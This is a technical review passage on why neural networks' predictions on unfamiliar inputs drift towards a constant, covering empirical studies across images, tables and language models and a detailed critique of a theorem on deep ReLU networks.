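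In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025), small networks learned to predict a structural property of proteins from nine measurements and were then tested on larger proteins. Networks without layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, made more extreme predictions and explained 31 percent of the variance in the new labels, against 50 percent for networks with it. This does not contradict a claim about high-dimensional data, because the networks had only nine inputs. The paper also tested age prediction on faces from an ethnicity group absent from training. The best networks explained 47 percent of the variance on that group, compared with 68 percent on familiar groups. A constant prediction would explain none, so these networks had lost some of the signal but were far from the OCS.

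A result from chemistry looks more like reversion. *S1-Omni* (2026) tested a model on molecules with unusually high or low values of eight properties. For some properties, its predictions were too close to the middle of the training range, so it overestimated low values and underestimated high ones. For others, such as heat capacity, its predictions stayed close to the true values. But the shift here is in the labels, and when molecules are chosen for their extreme values, almost any imperfect predictor will predict less extreme ones, even if the inputs are familiar.

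### Larger classifiers under corruption

The *TrustMix* experiments on ImageNet fit reversion better. The loss of a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) rose from 0.84 on clean images to 3.25 at the highest level of corruption. A uniform guess over 1,000 classes has a loss of $\log 1000$, or 6.9, so the network was still getting a good deal of information from the images. As corruption increased, its loss approached that of the constant fallback but never exceeded it, as we would expect from partial reversion.

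Its confidence also fell roughly in line with its accuracy. Expected calibration error, approximately the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 5.8 percent on clean images to 2.8 percent on corrupted ones. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the error rose from 6.3 to 28.8 percent. An overconfident network may still be less confident than it was on clean images, so the CIFAR-100 result is compatible with some movement towards the OCS. The two networks evidently differ in how far their predictions move towards the OCS relative to how much accuracy they lose.

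### Pretrained models for tables

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN learn from millions of synthetic datasets. The user supplies a table of labelled and unlabelled rows, and the model predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. The natural OCS is then the average of the supplied labels, since this is the best prediction that ignores the contents of the unlabelled row.

*GOTabPFN* (2026) gave one of these models a dataset called Colon, which has two classes, tumour and normal tissue, and then tested it on meaningless rows. Average confidence was 97 percent on real rows and about 80 percent on both random noise and rows with scrambled columns. Entropy rose from 0.11 to between 0.42 and 0.45. The predictions therefore moved towards an even split, as expected, but stayed well short of it, since an even split has an entropy of 0.69. Blank rows, with the same value in every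 column, got 88 percent confidence, more than the noise or scrambled rows, even though they carry no information about the tissue.

The results for regression conflict. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) gave TabPFN samples of $x^2$ with inputs between 1 and 2, then tested it on inputs up to 10. They report that its predictions stayed within the range of the training labels, though a prediction stuck at the top of that range is not the average label. By contrast, *TabularMath* (2026) found that TabPFN v2.5 followed the targets beyond the training range in tables built from school mathematics problems. Its median $R^2$ was 0.76, where 1 is perfect and a constant prediction scores at most 0. TabPFN v2.5 was the only one of nine methods with a positive median. The kind of function and the version of the model may both affect the result.

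A small transformer in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) came closer to the OCS. It estimated functions of ten variables from 40 examples in its input. When the test inputs were three times as spread out as in training, its normalised error rose from 0.23 to 0.77, and with larger shifts it stayed near the error of always predicting zero. As a query moved outwards along any one axis, the prediction settled at a finite value. Always predicting zero is the OCS if the targets average to zero, but a model could have a similar error without making constant predictions.

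*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents an alarm for tabular models, based on the idea that these models become uncertain about shifted data. The paper's theorem covers only extreme shifts. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the theorem's condition on ten benchmarks and found that none met it, but the effect the theorem describes still appeared on nine.

### Language models and word frequencies

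For a language model trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), the label marginal is the unigram distribution, which is the frequency of each token in the training text. This distribution is far from uniform because commas and articles are very common and most other tokens are rare. A prediction can therefore have high entropy without being close to the unigram distribution.

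*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that less confident predictions tended to be closer to the token frequencies (the unigram distribution). In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied the vector that a model multiplies by its output matrix to get the logits. They found one direction in that vector's space that by itself reproduces the unigram distribution fairly well. The amount of this direction in a prediction, $\lambda$, measures how strongly the token frequencies enter it, with $\lambda = 1$ meaning full strength and $\lambda = 0$ meaning not at all.

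In Llama models given 200 Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ was high at the start of a passage and fell as the context built up. When Liu and colleagues spliced two unrelated articles together, $\lambda$ jumped at the join and then fell again. When they shuffled the tokens for Llama-3.2-1B, $\lambda$ stayed high throughout. Larger models generally relied less on token frequencies, and in Llama-3.1-70B $\lambda$ even became slightly negative late in a passage, so the model was suppressing common tokens.

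These experiments extend the idea of a data-derived default to much larger models than Kang and colleagues used, but they mostly vary how informative the text is. A vague opening such as "In this world, we can find the" is ordinary English, and a prediction close to the token frequencies is a sensible response to it. Shuffled text is unfamiliar, but its earlier tokens also give little information about the next one beyond which words are common in the passage, so falling back on frequencies is roughly right. The counterpart of a cartoon cat would be text in an unfamiliar style whose next word a human reader could still predict.

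## How unfamiliar features lose magnitude inside the network

The first two premises of Kang and colleagues are that unfamiliar features fit the weight matrices less well than familiar ones, and that they therefore shrink as they pass through the layers. To judge either premise, one needs to know how a matrix acts on vectors that point in different directions.

### Strong and weak directions of a matrix

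The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$. The columns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the space of incoming features. The columns $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the space of results, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. Multiplying a feature $\phi$ by $W$ amounts to measuring how far $\phi$ extends along each $v_i$, multiplying that by $s_i$, and laying the result along $u_i$:

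$$W\phi = \sum_i s_i\,(v_i\cdot\phi)\,u_i, \qquad \|W\phi\|^2 = \sum_i s_i^2\,(v_i\cdot\phi)^2.$$

$W$ scales the part of a feature along each singular direction by that direction's singular value, so the part along a direction with a tiny singular value almost disappears. The vectors that $W$ maps to exactly zero form its null space.

Take the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & -1.2 \\ 0.06 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix}.$$

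Its strong direction is $v_1 = (0.8, -0.6)$, with a singular value of 2, and its weak direction is $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with a singular value of 0.1.

| Feature $\phi$ | Length of $\phi$ | Share of squared norm along $v_1$ | $W\phi$ | Length of $W\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 64% | (8, 0.3) | 8.0 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0% | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (30, 40) | 50 | 0% | (0, 5) | 5.0 |

The first two features are equally long, but after multiplication by the matrix, the first is 16 times as long as the second. The third column is each feature's alignment with the matrix, measured here using a single main direction. For a larger matrix, we add up the shares for the top few directions.

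A long feature can produce a large signal despite poor alignment, as the third row shows. Alignment can also fall without any loss of signal. Suppose a familiar feature extends 10 units along the main directions and 1 unit outside them, while an unfamiliar feature extends 10 units along them and 4 outside. Alignment falls from 99 to 86 percent, but if the matrix maps everything outside the main directions to zero, $W\phi$ has the same length for both features. Premise 1 therefore leads to premise 2 only if the unfamiliar feature is shorter along the main directions than the familiar one.

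### Why training lines up features and weights

When plain gradient descent updates a weight matrix on one example, the change is an error vector multiplied by the incoming feature, so every row of the matrix changes by some multiple of that feature. Training therefore changes the matrix only in directions spanned by the training features. In all other directions, the matrix keeps its random starting values. Weight decay, a common extra step that pulls every weight slightly towards zero, gradually erases those values.

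A similar argument applies to the layers below. The error signal that reaches the last-layer feature $h$ lies entirely within the directions that the classifier's matrix uses, so training does not directly shape the rest of $h$. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) argue that the network still behaves much like a random one in these remaining directions.

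Depth makes the preference for a few directions stronger. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, review a result for linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinearity. If $L$ weight matrices multiply to a matrix $A$ with singular values $\sigma_i$, the smallest possible sum of their squared norms is

$$L\sum_i \sigma_i^{2/L}.$$

Weight decay penalises this sum. In a single layer, the penalty is 2 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 1, and 4 for one with singular values 2 and 0, so it is lower when the signal is spread over two directions. With ten layers, the penalties are 20 and 11.5, so it is lower when the signal is concentrated in one direction. Researchers have proved related results for nonlinear networks under particular conditions, and Kang and colleagues' theorem builds on one of these results.

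Low-rank features don't guarantee low-rank weights. Ledent and colleagues point out that if the training features at some layer lie in a subspace of $r$ dimensions, a matrix of rank at most $r$ can transform them exactly as the layer's weight matrix does. The actual matrix may still have a higher rank. The training data therefore don't determine how the layer responds to features outside that subspace, which depends on the initial weights, the weight decay and the optimiser.

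A familiar signal keeps its size over many layers only if the output directions of each matrix also match the strong input directions of the next. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studies this match and the effective rank of the weights in networks for images, speech and language.

### Measurements layer by layer

Kang and colleagues measured magnitude with the ratio

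$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\,\|W_i\phi_i\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\,\|W_i\phi_i\|^2},$$

which is 1 if unfamiliar and familiar inputs produce equally large signals at layer $i$ on average. They computed it at several layers of a small four-layer network for MNIST and of a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar inputs were again rotated digits and noisy pictures. In the later layers, the ratio fell consistently as the rotation or noise increased, and the fall was larger the further the signal had travelled.

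At one layer in each network, they also measured alignment, which is the share of the feature's squared norm that lies in the top singular directions of the next weight matrix. This share also fell with rotation and noise. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet showed the same two trends on sketches and artistic renditions, so the pattern is not limited to small networks or artificial corruptions.

These results agree with premises 1 and 2, but they don't show how much of the loss of magnitude comes from poor alignment, because the ratio at a late layer also reflects changes to the feature in earlier layers. Dividing $\|W_i\phi_i\|^2$ by $\|\phi_i\|^2$ at every layer would isolate the effect of direction. The ratio also compares averages of squared norms, which a few very long features can dominate. It could therefore fall because all unfamiliar features became somewhat shorter, or because only the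 longest ones did.

The growth with depth looks like compounding. If every layer kept only 80 percent of an unfamiliar feature's squared norm relative to a familiar one, ten layers would leave 11 percent. In a ResNet, however, each block adds its result to its input, so a feature that the block's weights suppress still reaches the next block. Each layer can therefore suppress unfamiliar features without the losses multiplying in this way.

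Weight decay can't be the whole cause. Kang and colleagues used it for their MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks but not for the networks that predicted age from faces. Features at the internal layer the researchers examined in those networks also became smaller as the faces became more blurred.

Several other groups have found that the later layers lose useful information. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, attached classifiers to the middle layers of trained networks and found that features there were less sensitive to distribution shift than last-layer features. A doctoral thesis by Masarczyk describes the later layers as a "tunnel" that compresses features already made separable by class in earlier layers. The more compressed features generalise better within the training distribution and worse outside it. But Harun, Lee and colleagues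 (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 10,584 simple classifiers on features from different layers and found that this tunnel effect is not universal. These studies measured accuracy rather than magnitude, so they support premise 2 only indirectly.

### What layer normalisation changes

Kang and colleagues repeated the measurements with three versions of each network: without normalisation, with batch normalisation and with layer normalisation. For MNIST they used the four-layer network, and for CIFAR-10 they used AlexNet, an older image network. They kept all other training details the same. The trends were similar in all three versions.

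Batch normalisation barely changes what the ratio means. After training, it shifts and scales each activation by amounts that don't depend on the input, so one can fold it into the weights and biases. An unfamiliar feature that is small before normalisation can therefore still be small afterwards.

For each input separately, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. It then usually applies learned scale factors and adds learned constants. Without these learned terms, the output of a layer with $d$ units always has a squared norm of $d$, so the ratio between the norms of familiar and unfamiliar features is 1 whatever the network has learned. The ratio for $W\phi$ can still differ from 1 because it depends on the feature's direction.

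The loss of magnitude can still matter because the layer adds its bias before the rescaling. Suppose a layer with two units has $W\phi = (3, -3)$ and a bias of $(-1, 1)$. The sum is $(2, -2)$, which layer normalisation turns into $(1, -1)$. If the signal is ten times smaller, the sum is $(-0.7, 0.7)$ and the normalised result is $(-1, 1)$. This result is as long as the first, but it is the same as the bias alone would give. The switch is abrupt with only two units and would be gradual in a wide layer. Without a bias, both signals would give $(1, -1)$, and the shrinkage would have no effect.

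In a network with layer normalisation, a small signal turns into a constant direction instead of a short vector. This depends on how large $W\phi$ is relative to the constants added to it before the next normalisation. Kang and colleagues' ratio compares $W\phi$ for unfamiliar inputs with $W\phi$ for familiar ones, but it doesn't compare $W\phi$ with those constants.

### The norm before and after the last matrix

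Papers on this subject use "feature norm" for two quantities. Many OOD detectors use $\|h\|$, the length of the last-layer feature before it is multiplied by the classifier's matrix $W$. The output depends on $Wh$, and Kang and colleagues' ratio compares its length, $\|Wh\|$, at the last layer. The third feature in the table above is ten times as long as the first, but it is shorter than the first after multiplication by $W$. A detector that treats short features as unfamiliar would accept the third feature as familiar, even though its main-direction signal is zero.

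Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) point out in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* that adding any multiple of a null-space vector to a feature leaves the layer's output unchanged. So $\|h\|$ can be arbitrarily large while $Wh$ stays the same, and a fall in $\|Wh\|$ does not imply a fall in $\|h\|$. If the only poor fit is between $h$ and the last matrix, $h$ keeps its full length.

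The two norms are connected because $h$ is itself the output of an earlier layer. If that layer's signal vanishes, only its bias remains, and $h$ is short only if the positive entries of the bias are small. Pearce and colleagues found short last-layer features for unfamiliar inputs, as we would expect if earlier layers suppress the signal and have modest biases. This finding is not evidence that the features align poorly with the last matrix. If a network applies layer normalisation just before the classifier, as many transformers do, $\|h\|$ may be almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, however much of the signal the network has lost.

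### Nine directions out of 512

Neural collapse gives a rough idea of how much signal poor alignment could remove. With ten classes, the class means measured from their common centre add up to zero, so they span at most nine dimensions, and the classifier's rows line up with them. This is consistent with the softmax, whose output doesn't change when the same amount is added to all ten logits and so depends only on the nine independent differences between them.

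If $h$ has 512 entries and points in a random direction from the same centre, on average $9/512$, or 1.8 percent, of its squared norm lies in these nine dimensions, so its projection onto them has about 13 percent of its length. A fully collapsed training feature lies entirely within them. If the correct logit for a training image exceeds the other nine by 10, the confidence is 99.96 percent. In a network without biases, a random feature of the same length would typically get a top confidence of about 18 percent, not far from the even split of 10 percent.

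This calculation is suggestive, but its main assumption, that unfamiliar features point in random directions, is doubtful. The same layers that push familiar features into the class directions also process unfamiliar inputs, and a cartoon cat shares ears and whiskers with the cats in the training set. Zöngür and colleagues argue that training with cross-entropy biases unfamiliar features towards the class directions too. The calculation also assumes equal lengths and complete collapse, but even the features of ordinary test images do not collapse completely.

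The number of classes also affects how much signal is lost when features align poorly with the last matrix. The ImageNet ResNet50 that Zöngür and colleagues studied has 2,048 last-layer features and 1,000 classes. A random feature would keep $999/2048$ of its squared norm, or 49 percent, in the 999 class directions, and 70 percent of its length. Poor alignment could therefore explain a large loss of signal in this network only if the output depended mainly on the strongest of those directions. Zöngür and colleagues also report that activations vary strongly in directions that barely affect the classifier's output.

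In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and tracked the cosine between each class mean and the average feature of unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The cosines tended towards zero during training, so the average unfamiliar feature became nearly perpendicular to all the class means. For the ResNet, this is unlikely to be because long features pointing towards different classes cancelled in the average. Its last-layer features are averages of ReLU outputs, so neither the features nor their dot products with the class means can be negative. The dot products therefore can't cancel, and most of the individual products must have been small too.

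Ben Ammar and colleagues also tested how well alignment separates familiar from unfamiliar images, measuring it as the share of a feature's norm that the classifier uses. For the ResNet-18, the AUROC was 96 percent for SVHN and 86 percent for CIFAR-100, whose images look more like those of CIFAR-10. For networks trained on ImageNet, the average AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets was 91 percent with a vision transformer and 59 percent with SwinV2, another transformer. Softmax confidence did better on SwinV2, with an AUROC of 79 percent. SwinV2's confidence evidently fell on unfamiliar images for a reason that this measure of alignment hardly detects.

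Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, trained ResNet-50 networks on eight datasets that each contained a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite images. On six of them, the features effectively used about as many directions as there were classes. Unfamiliar features had more squared norm outside the main directions than familiar ones in 38 of 40 comparisons. This supports the idea that unfamiliar features lie partly outside the familiar subspace but, as in the example with 10 units inside and 4 outside, doesn't show whether they lost magnitude inside it. In the most compressed networks, training had suppressed the outside directions for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and standard detectors often missed even extreme shifts.

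### When the null space hides the shift

A matrix returns zero for an unfamiliar feature that lies entirely in its null space, so only the constants determine the output. But when only the difference between the unfamiliar feature and a familiar one lies in the null space, the matrix returns the same result for both, and the network gives its usual confident answer. Pearce and colleagues found that this kind of overlap is a large source of detection errors.

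Cook and colleagues had the second effect in mind when they added large amounts of null-space noise to an image. A person would see a heavily corrupted picture, but the network's output stayed the same. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that training on a single kind of image can discard everything that marks an input as another kind. In one test, 53 percent of MNIST digits passed as familiar at a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images. Premise 1 therefore requires an unfamiliar input to lack enough of what the weights respond to, and not just to differ in ways they ignore.

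Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023), in *Don't forget the nullspace!*, connect null spaces to errors on new visual styles, a setting closer to the covariate shift that Kang and colleagues study. They trained networks on datasets that included rotated digits, photographs and drawings, and wildlife camera pictures, and found that test data from a new domain fell into the null space of the features learnt in training. Performance on the new domains consistently improved when they projected the features at intermediate layers onto only the directions that gave the highest training accuracy.

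Removing a part of a feature that the next matrix maps to exactly zero would change nothing, so the later layers must have responded to at least some of what the projection removed to produce the improvement. Unfamiliar features in these networks probably contained interference as well as a weaker signal, and interference can push a prediction away from the constants as easily as towards them.

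## What the theorem on deep ReLU networks establishes

Kang and colleagues support their measurements with a mathematical argument about a simplified network. Proposition 4.1 gives a minimum size for the features of familiar inputs. Theorem 4.1 gives a maximum size for the output on unfamiliar inputs whose features have only a small component in one particular direction. The main step of the proposition is sound. However, the theorem's maximum is never lower than a maximum that holds for every input, familiar or not, so the theorem does not show that unfamiliar inputs get smaller outputs.

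This conclusion is based on the printed proof, checked line by line against the paper it builds on, *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*. In that paper, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) studied when training leads to low-rank weight matrices. Kang and colleagues may have a better argument than the one in their appendix.

### The simplified network

The network has $L$ layers, ReLU units and no biases:

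$$\phi_1 = x, \qquad \phi_{i+1} = \sigma(W_i\phi_i), \qquad f(x) = W_L\phi_L.$$

The output $f(x)$ is a single number, and its sign gives the predicted class. Each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, every input has length at most 1, and the loss is the exponential loss $e^{-yf(x)}$. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Such a network is homogeneous, meaning that doubling all the weights multiplies the output by $2^L$. Doubling the input doubles the output, and a zero input gives a zero output. The only constant prediction this network can revert to is therefore zero, whatever the mix of labels. The theorem can at best explain why the signal shrinks (premises 1 and 2), but not why the remaining constant should be a good prediction. To address that question, Kang and colleagues add a bias to the last layer in a separate proposition, which the next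 section covers.

### Why familiar features cannot be very short

The largest singular value of a matrix, $s_1(W)$, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never lengthens a vector, because it only replaces negative entries with zero. Following the signal from layer $j$ to the output therefore gives

$$|f(x)| \le s_1(W_L)\cdots s_1(W_j)\,\|\phi_j\|.$$

Kang and colleagues assume that every $s_1(W_i)$ is at most $C_0^{1/L}$. With $C_0 \ge 1$, the product of the singular values is then at most $C_0$. Suppose the network also classifies a training example correctly with a margin of $\gamma$, meaning that $y f(x) \ge \gamma$. Then

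$$\gamma \le |f(x)| \le C_0\|\phi_j\|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\phi_j\| \ge \gamma/C_0.$$

For example, if the margin is 1 and $C_0$ is 4, no training example can have a feature shorter than 0.25 at any layer, because the later layers could not produce an output of 1 from a shorter feature.

Proposition 4.1 extends this to the average feature norm of new inputs from the training distribution. It uses a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. With $N$ training examples and layers of width $m$, the minimum becomes

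$$\frac{1}{C_0}\left(\gamma - \tilde{\mathcal O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{C_1\log m}{N\gamma}\right)\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails and $\tilde{\mathcal O}$ hides constants and logarithms.

The extension is much weaker than the statement about training examples, because $C_1$ must be at least $C_0^{3L/2}$. For ten layers and $C_0 = 2$, that is about 33,000. If the width is 100 and the margin is 1, the last term only falls below 1 with about 150,000 training examples, even ignoring the hidden factors. With twenty layers it takes about five billion. (The appendix states the conditions on $C_0$ and $C_1$ differently from the main text, but its derivation uses the main text's limit on the singular values.)

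The proposition also doesn't mention unfamiliar inputs. Showing that their features are smaller requires an upper limit on feature size that is lower for these inputs than for inputs in general.

### Gradient flow and small weights

Theorem 4.1 builds on a known result about gradient flow. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can always reduce the exponential loss further by scaling up its weights. The weights therefore grow without limit, while their direction converges. As they grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss. If the outputs for two examples are 10 and 20, both with the correct sign, the first example contributes about 22,000 times as much loss as the second.

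This favours weights that give the largest possible minimum margin for their size, or equivalently the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_W\ \frac12\sum_i\|W_i\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n f(x_n)\ge 1 \text{ for every } n.$$

Here $\|W\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Timor and colleagues showed that the weight matrices in a solution to this problem have low stable rank on average if the network is deep enough.

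Their proof starts with a shallower network of depth $L'$ that already achieves a margin of 1, with layers of Frobenius norm at most $B$. They make it deeper by adding layers that only pass the answer along, and rescale the weights to spread the norm over all the layers. The optimal deep network can't have a larger total norm than this construction, and its layers must all have the same Frobenius norm, since otherwise one could reduce the total by shifting scale from one layer to another. This gives an upper limit on each layer's Frobenius norm. But the network turns an input of length at most 1 into an output of at least 1, so its largest singular values must have a product of at least 1. Combining the two limits gives

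$$\frac1L\sum_i\frac{s_1(W_i)}{\|W_i\|_F} \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{\sqrt2}{B}\right)^{L'/L}\sqrt{\frac{L}{L+1}}.$$

The stable rank is the inverse square of the ratio on the left. As the depth $L$ grows, the right-hand side tends to $1/\sqrt2$, which corresponds to a stable rank of 2.

The 2 comes from the ReLU. The added layers must pass on both positive and negative answers, and a single ReLU channel would turn the negative ones into zero. Timor and colleagues therefore use two channels, one for the answer and one for its negative. For regression with non-negative labels, one channel is enough, and they show in a separate theorem that the average ratio then tends to 1. Neither bound depends on the network's width, although Kang and colleagues write that greater width strengthens the low-rank bias.

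### How much a low-rank layer suppresses

If $r$ is the stable rank of a matrix, the squares of all its singular values add up to $r s_1^2$. Everything outside the dominant direction therefore has to share $(r-1)s_1^2$, and the second singular value satisfies

$$s_2 \le s_1\sqrt{r-1}.$$

If the stable rank is 1.01, a feature perpendicular to the dominant direction produces at most 10 percent of the signal that a feature of the same length would produce along that direction. If the stable rank is 2, the limit rises to 100 percent, which is no restriction because no direction can produce more signal than the dominant one. The argument therefore depends on whether the stable rank approaches 1 or 2.

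In the appendix, Kang and colleagues rederive Timor and colleagues' inequality correctly, including the factor $1/\sqrt2$. But they state the result as $C_1^{1/L}\sqrt{L/(L+1)}$, with $C_1$ a universal constant (different from the $C_1$ in the proposition). The $L$-th root of a fixed positive number tends to 1, so in this form the stable rank seems to approach 1 as the network gets deeper. However, the derivation does not take the $L$-th root of the factor $1/\sqrt2$. For $C_1^{1/L}$ to include that factor, $C_1$ would have to shrink exponentially with depth, so it would not be a constant.

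The table shows the difference for a shallow network with two layers and $B = 2$, assuming that all layers of the deep network have the same stable rank. The "leftover" is $\sqrt{r-1}$, the limit on the signal from outside the dominant direction.

| Depth | Stable rank, original bound | Leftover | Stable rank, factor absorbed | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.53 | 1.24 | 1.35 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.18 |
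| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Absorbing the factor would imply that a very deep network suppresses nearly everything outside one direction, but the original bound doesn't imply any suppression at these depths.

### From the average layer to every layer

Timor and colleagues' result is about the average over layers, but the appendix applies it to every layer. Individual layers can differ a lot from the average. For instance, if half the layers had a stable rank of 1 and the other half a stable rank of 4, the average ratio would be 0.75, which is above $1/\sqrt2$.

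At least one layer must do as well as the average, but the last layer could be the only one that does. Its matrix always has rank 1, because the network has only one output and so the matrix has only one row.

### The final bound

If $K$ is the appendix's upper bound on $\|W_j\|_F / s_1(W_j)$, then the part of $W_j$ outside its dominant direction has size at most $s_1(W_j)\sqrt{K^2-1}$. Kang and colleagues then replace this bound with the larger $s_1(W_j)K$. The inequality still holds, but dropping the $-1$ loses all the information about low rank. For a rank-one matrix, $K$ can be 1, so the first bound is zero while the second is $s_1(W_j)$.

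The theorem supposes that the features of unfamiliar inputs have an average component of at most $\epsilon$ along the dominant direction at some layer. It concludes that, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathbb E_{\text{OOD}}|f(x)| \lesssim C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right).$$

The second term in the brackets, $K$, is at least 1 because a matrix's Frobenius norm is never smaller than its largest singular value. So even if $\epsilon$ is zero, the bound is at least $C_0$. The assumption on the singular values already implies that $|f(x)| \le C_0\|x\| \le C_0$ for every input, including the training examples, so the theorem adds nothing to its assumptions.

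Restoring the $-1$ alone would not make the bound useful, because with the correct factor of $1/\sqrt2$, $K^2$ tends to 2 and $\sqrt{K^2-1}$ also tends to 1. That would require the stable rank to approach 1.

The proof also has two smaller problems. First, it treats an average of at most $\epsilon$ as if it implied an average square of at most $\epsilon^2$. If 1 percent of inputs have a component of 1 and the rest have none, the average and the average square are both 0.01, but $\epsilon^2$ is 0.0001 when $\epsilon = 0.01$. Second, the proof writes the dominant part of the matrix as $s_1vv^{\mathsf T}$, which assumes that its input and output directions are the same. Treating inputs individually could fix the first problem, and allowing two different directions could fix the second.

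### A training example outside the dominant direction

The difficulty is not just that the proof is loose. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, give a minimum-norm network in which a training example has no component at all along the dominant direction. The network has three layers and two training examples, $(\tfrac12, 0)$ with label $+1$ and $(0, \tfrac1{10})$ with label $-1$. Its weights are approximately

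$$W_1 = W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1.26 & 0\\ 0 & 2.15\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_3 = (1.26,\ -2.15).$$

For inputs without negative entries, the network's output is $2x_1 - 10x_2$, which gives exactly $+1$ and $-1$ on the two examples. The dominant direction of the middle matrix is the second axis. The positive example reaches this matrix as $(0.63, 0)$, perpendicular to that direction, but the network still outputs 1.

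The stable rank of the middle matrix is 1.34. If both examples were equally long, it would be 2. With more layers of the same kind and suitably rescaled weights, the network still fits the two examples and the stable rank gets closer to 2, although El Harzli and colleagues prove that the norm is minimal only for three layers.

This construction was originally meant to show that changing one training example can greatly change the network. It also shows why one dominant direction is not enough for a ReLU classifier. The two classes can use separate channels, in which case the weaker channel is as necessary as the stronger one.

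### What survives

A conditional version of the argument does work. Suppose one layer has a matrix of rank exactly one, $W_k = s\,uv^{\mathsf T}$, which reads only the direction $v$. If $v\cdot\phi_k$ is positive, the layer's output is

$$\sigma(W_k\phi_k) = (v\cdot\phi_k)\,\sigma(su).$$

The vector $\sigma(su)$ doesn't depend on the input, and the remaining layers are homogeneous, so when $v\cdot\phi_k$ is positive, the network's output is $v\cdot\phi_k$ times a constant. When $v\cdot\phi_k$ is negative, the constant is different. El Harzli and colleagues prove this as a lemma. Any input whose feature is perpendicular to $v$ therefore gets an output of zero, however long the feature is. One such layer is enough, because the later layers depend on the input only through $v\cdot\phi_k$.

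If the layer is only close to rank one, the part left over after the rank-one approximation introduces an error. El Harzli and colleagues bound this error in proportion to the amount by which their measure of stable rank exceeds 1, but the bound should be proportional to the square root of that amount. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.1 has a stable rank of 1.01, which exceeds 1 by 0.01, and its leftover part has size 0.1, the square root of 0.01. The lemma still holds with this correction, but the layer has to be much closer to rank one for the same accuracy.

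Guaranteeing a stable rank close to 1 through depth alone takes a very deep network. For non-negative labels, where the bound does approach 1, and with the same two-layer shallow network and $B=2$ as before, guaranteeing a layer with a stable rank of at most 1.01 takes 279 layers. A stable rank of 1.0001, which corresponds to a leftover of 1 percent, takes about 28,000. El Harzli and colleagues also remark that guarantees from these inequalities need an "exponentially deep network", but they apply the non-negative theorem to labels of $+1$ and $-1$, which it doesn't cover. They also point out that low-rank layers already appear in trained networks of modest depth, so real networks may do much better than the inequalities guarantee.

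Even a correct version of the theorem would only compare outputs with the training margin, which it fixes at 1. Under gradient flow, the actual weights keep growing, and all outputs grow with them. If the output on an unfamiliar input is a tenth of the output on a familiar one, it is still 10 when the familiar output reaches 100, and an output of 10 is enough for near-certainty under the logistic loss.

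### Assumptions that may fail in practice

The low-rank result requires a global optimum of the minimum-norm problem, but gradient flow guarantees only a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point, which satisfies first-order conditions for an optimum. A KKT point may not be the global optimum, just as a point where a function's derivative is zero may not be its minimum. Kang and colleagues include the global optimum as a condition in their rank lemma but not in their theorem.

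*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) constructs a dataset on which a two-layer ReLU network, starting from random weights, has a positive probability of converging in a direction that is not even a local optimum of the margin-maximization problem. For fully connected linear networks of any depth, however, the paper proves that gradient flow reaches a global optimum in which every matrix has rank one. A linear network can carry both positive and negative outputs along one direction, so it doesn't need a second.

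Timor and colleagues also report negative results for shallow ReLU networks. They trained networks with two layers of two units on two examples, using squared error. A solution with a rank-one first layer existed, but of the 288 runs, 79 reached a negligible loss and none of these had weight matrices close to rank one. Results for other two-layer networks are more favourable, but *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) summarises them as showing that the first layer's stable rank is bounded, which is weaker than a stable rank near 1.

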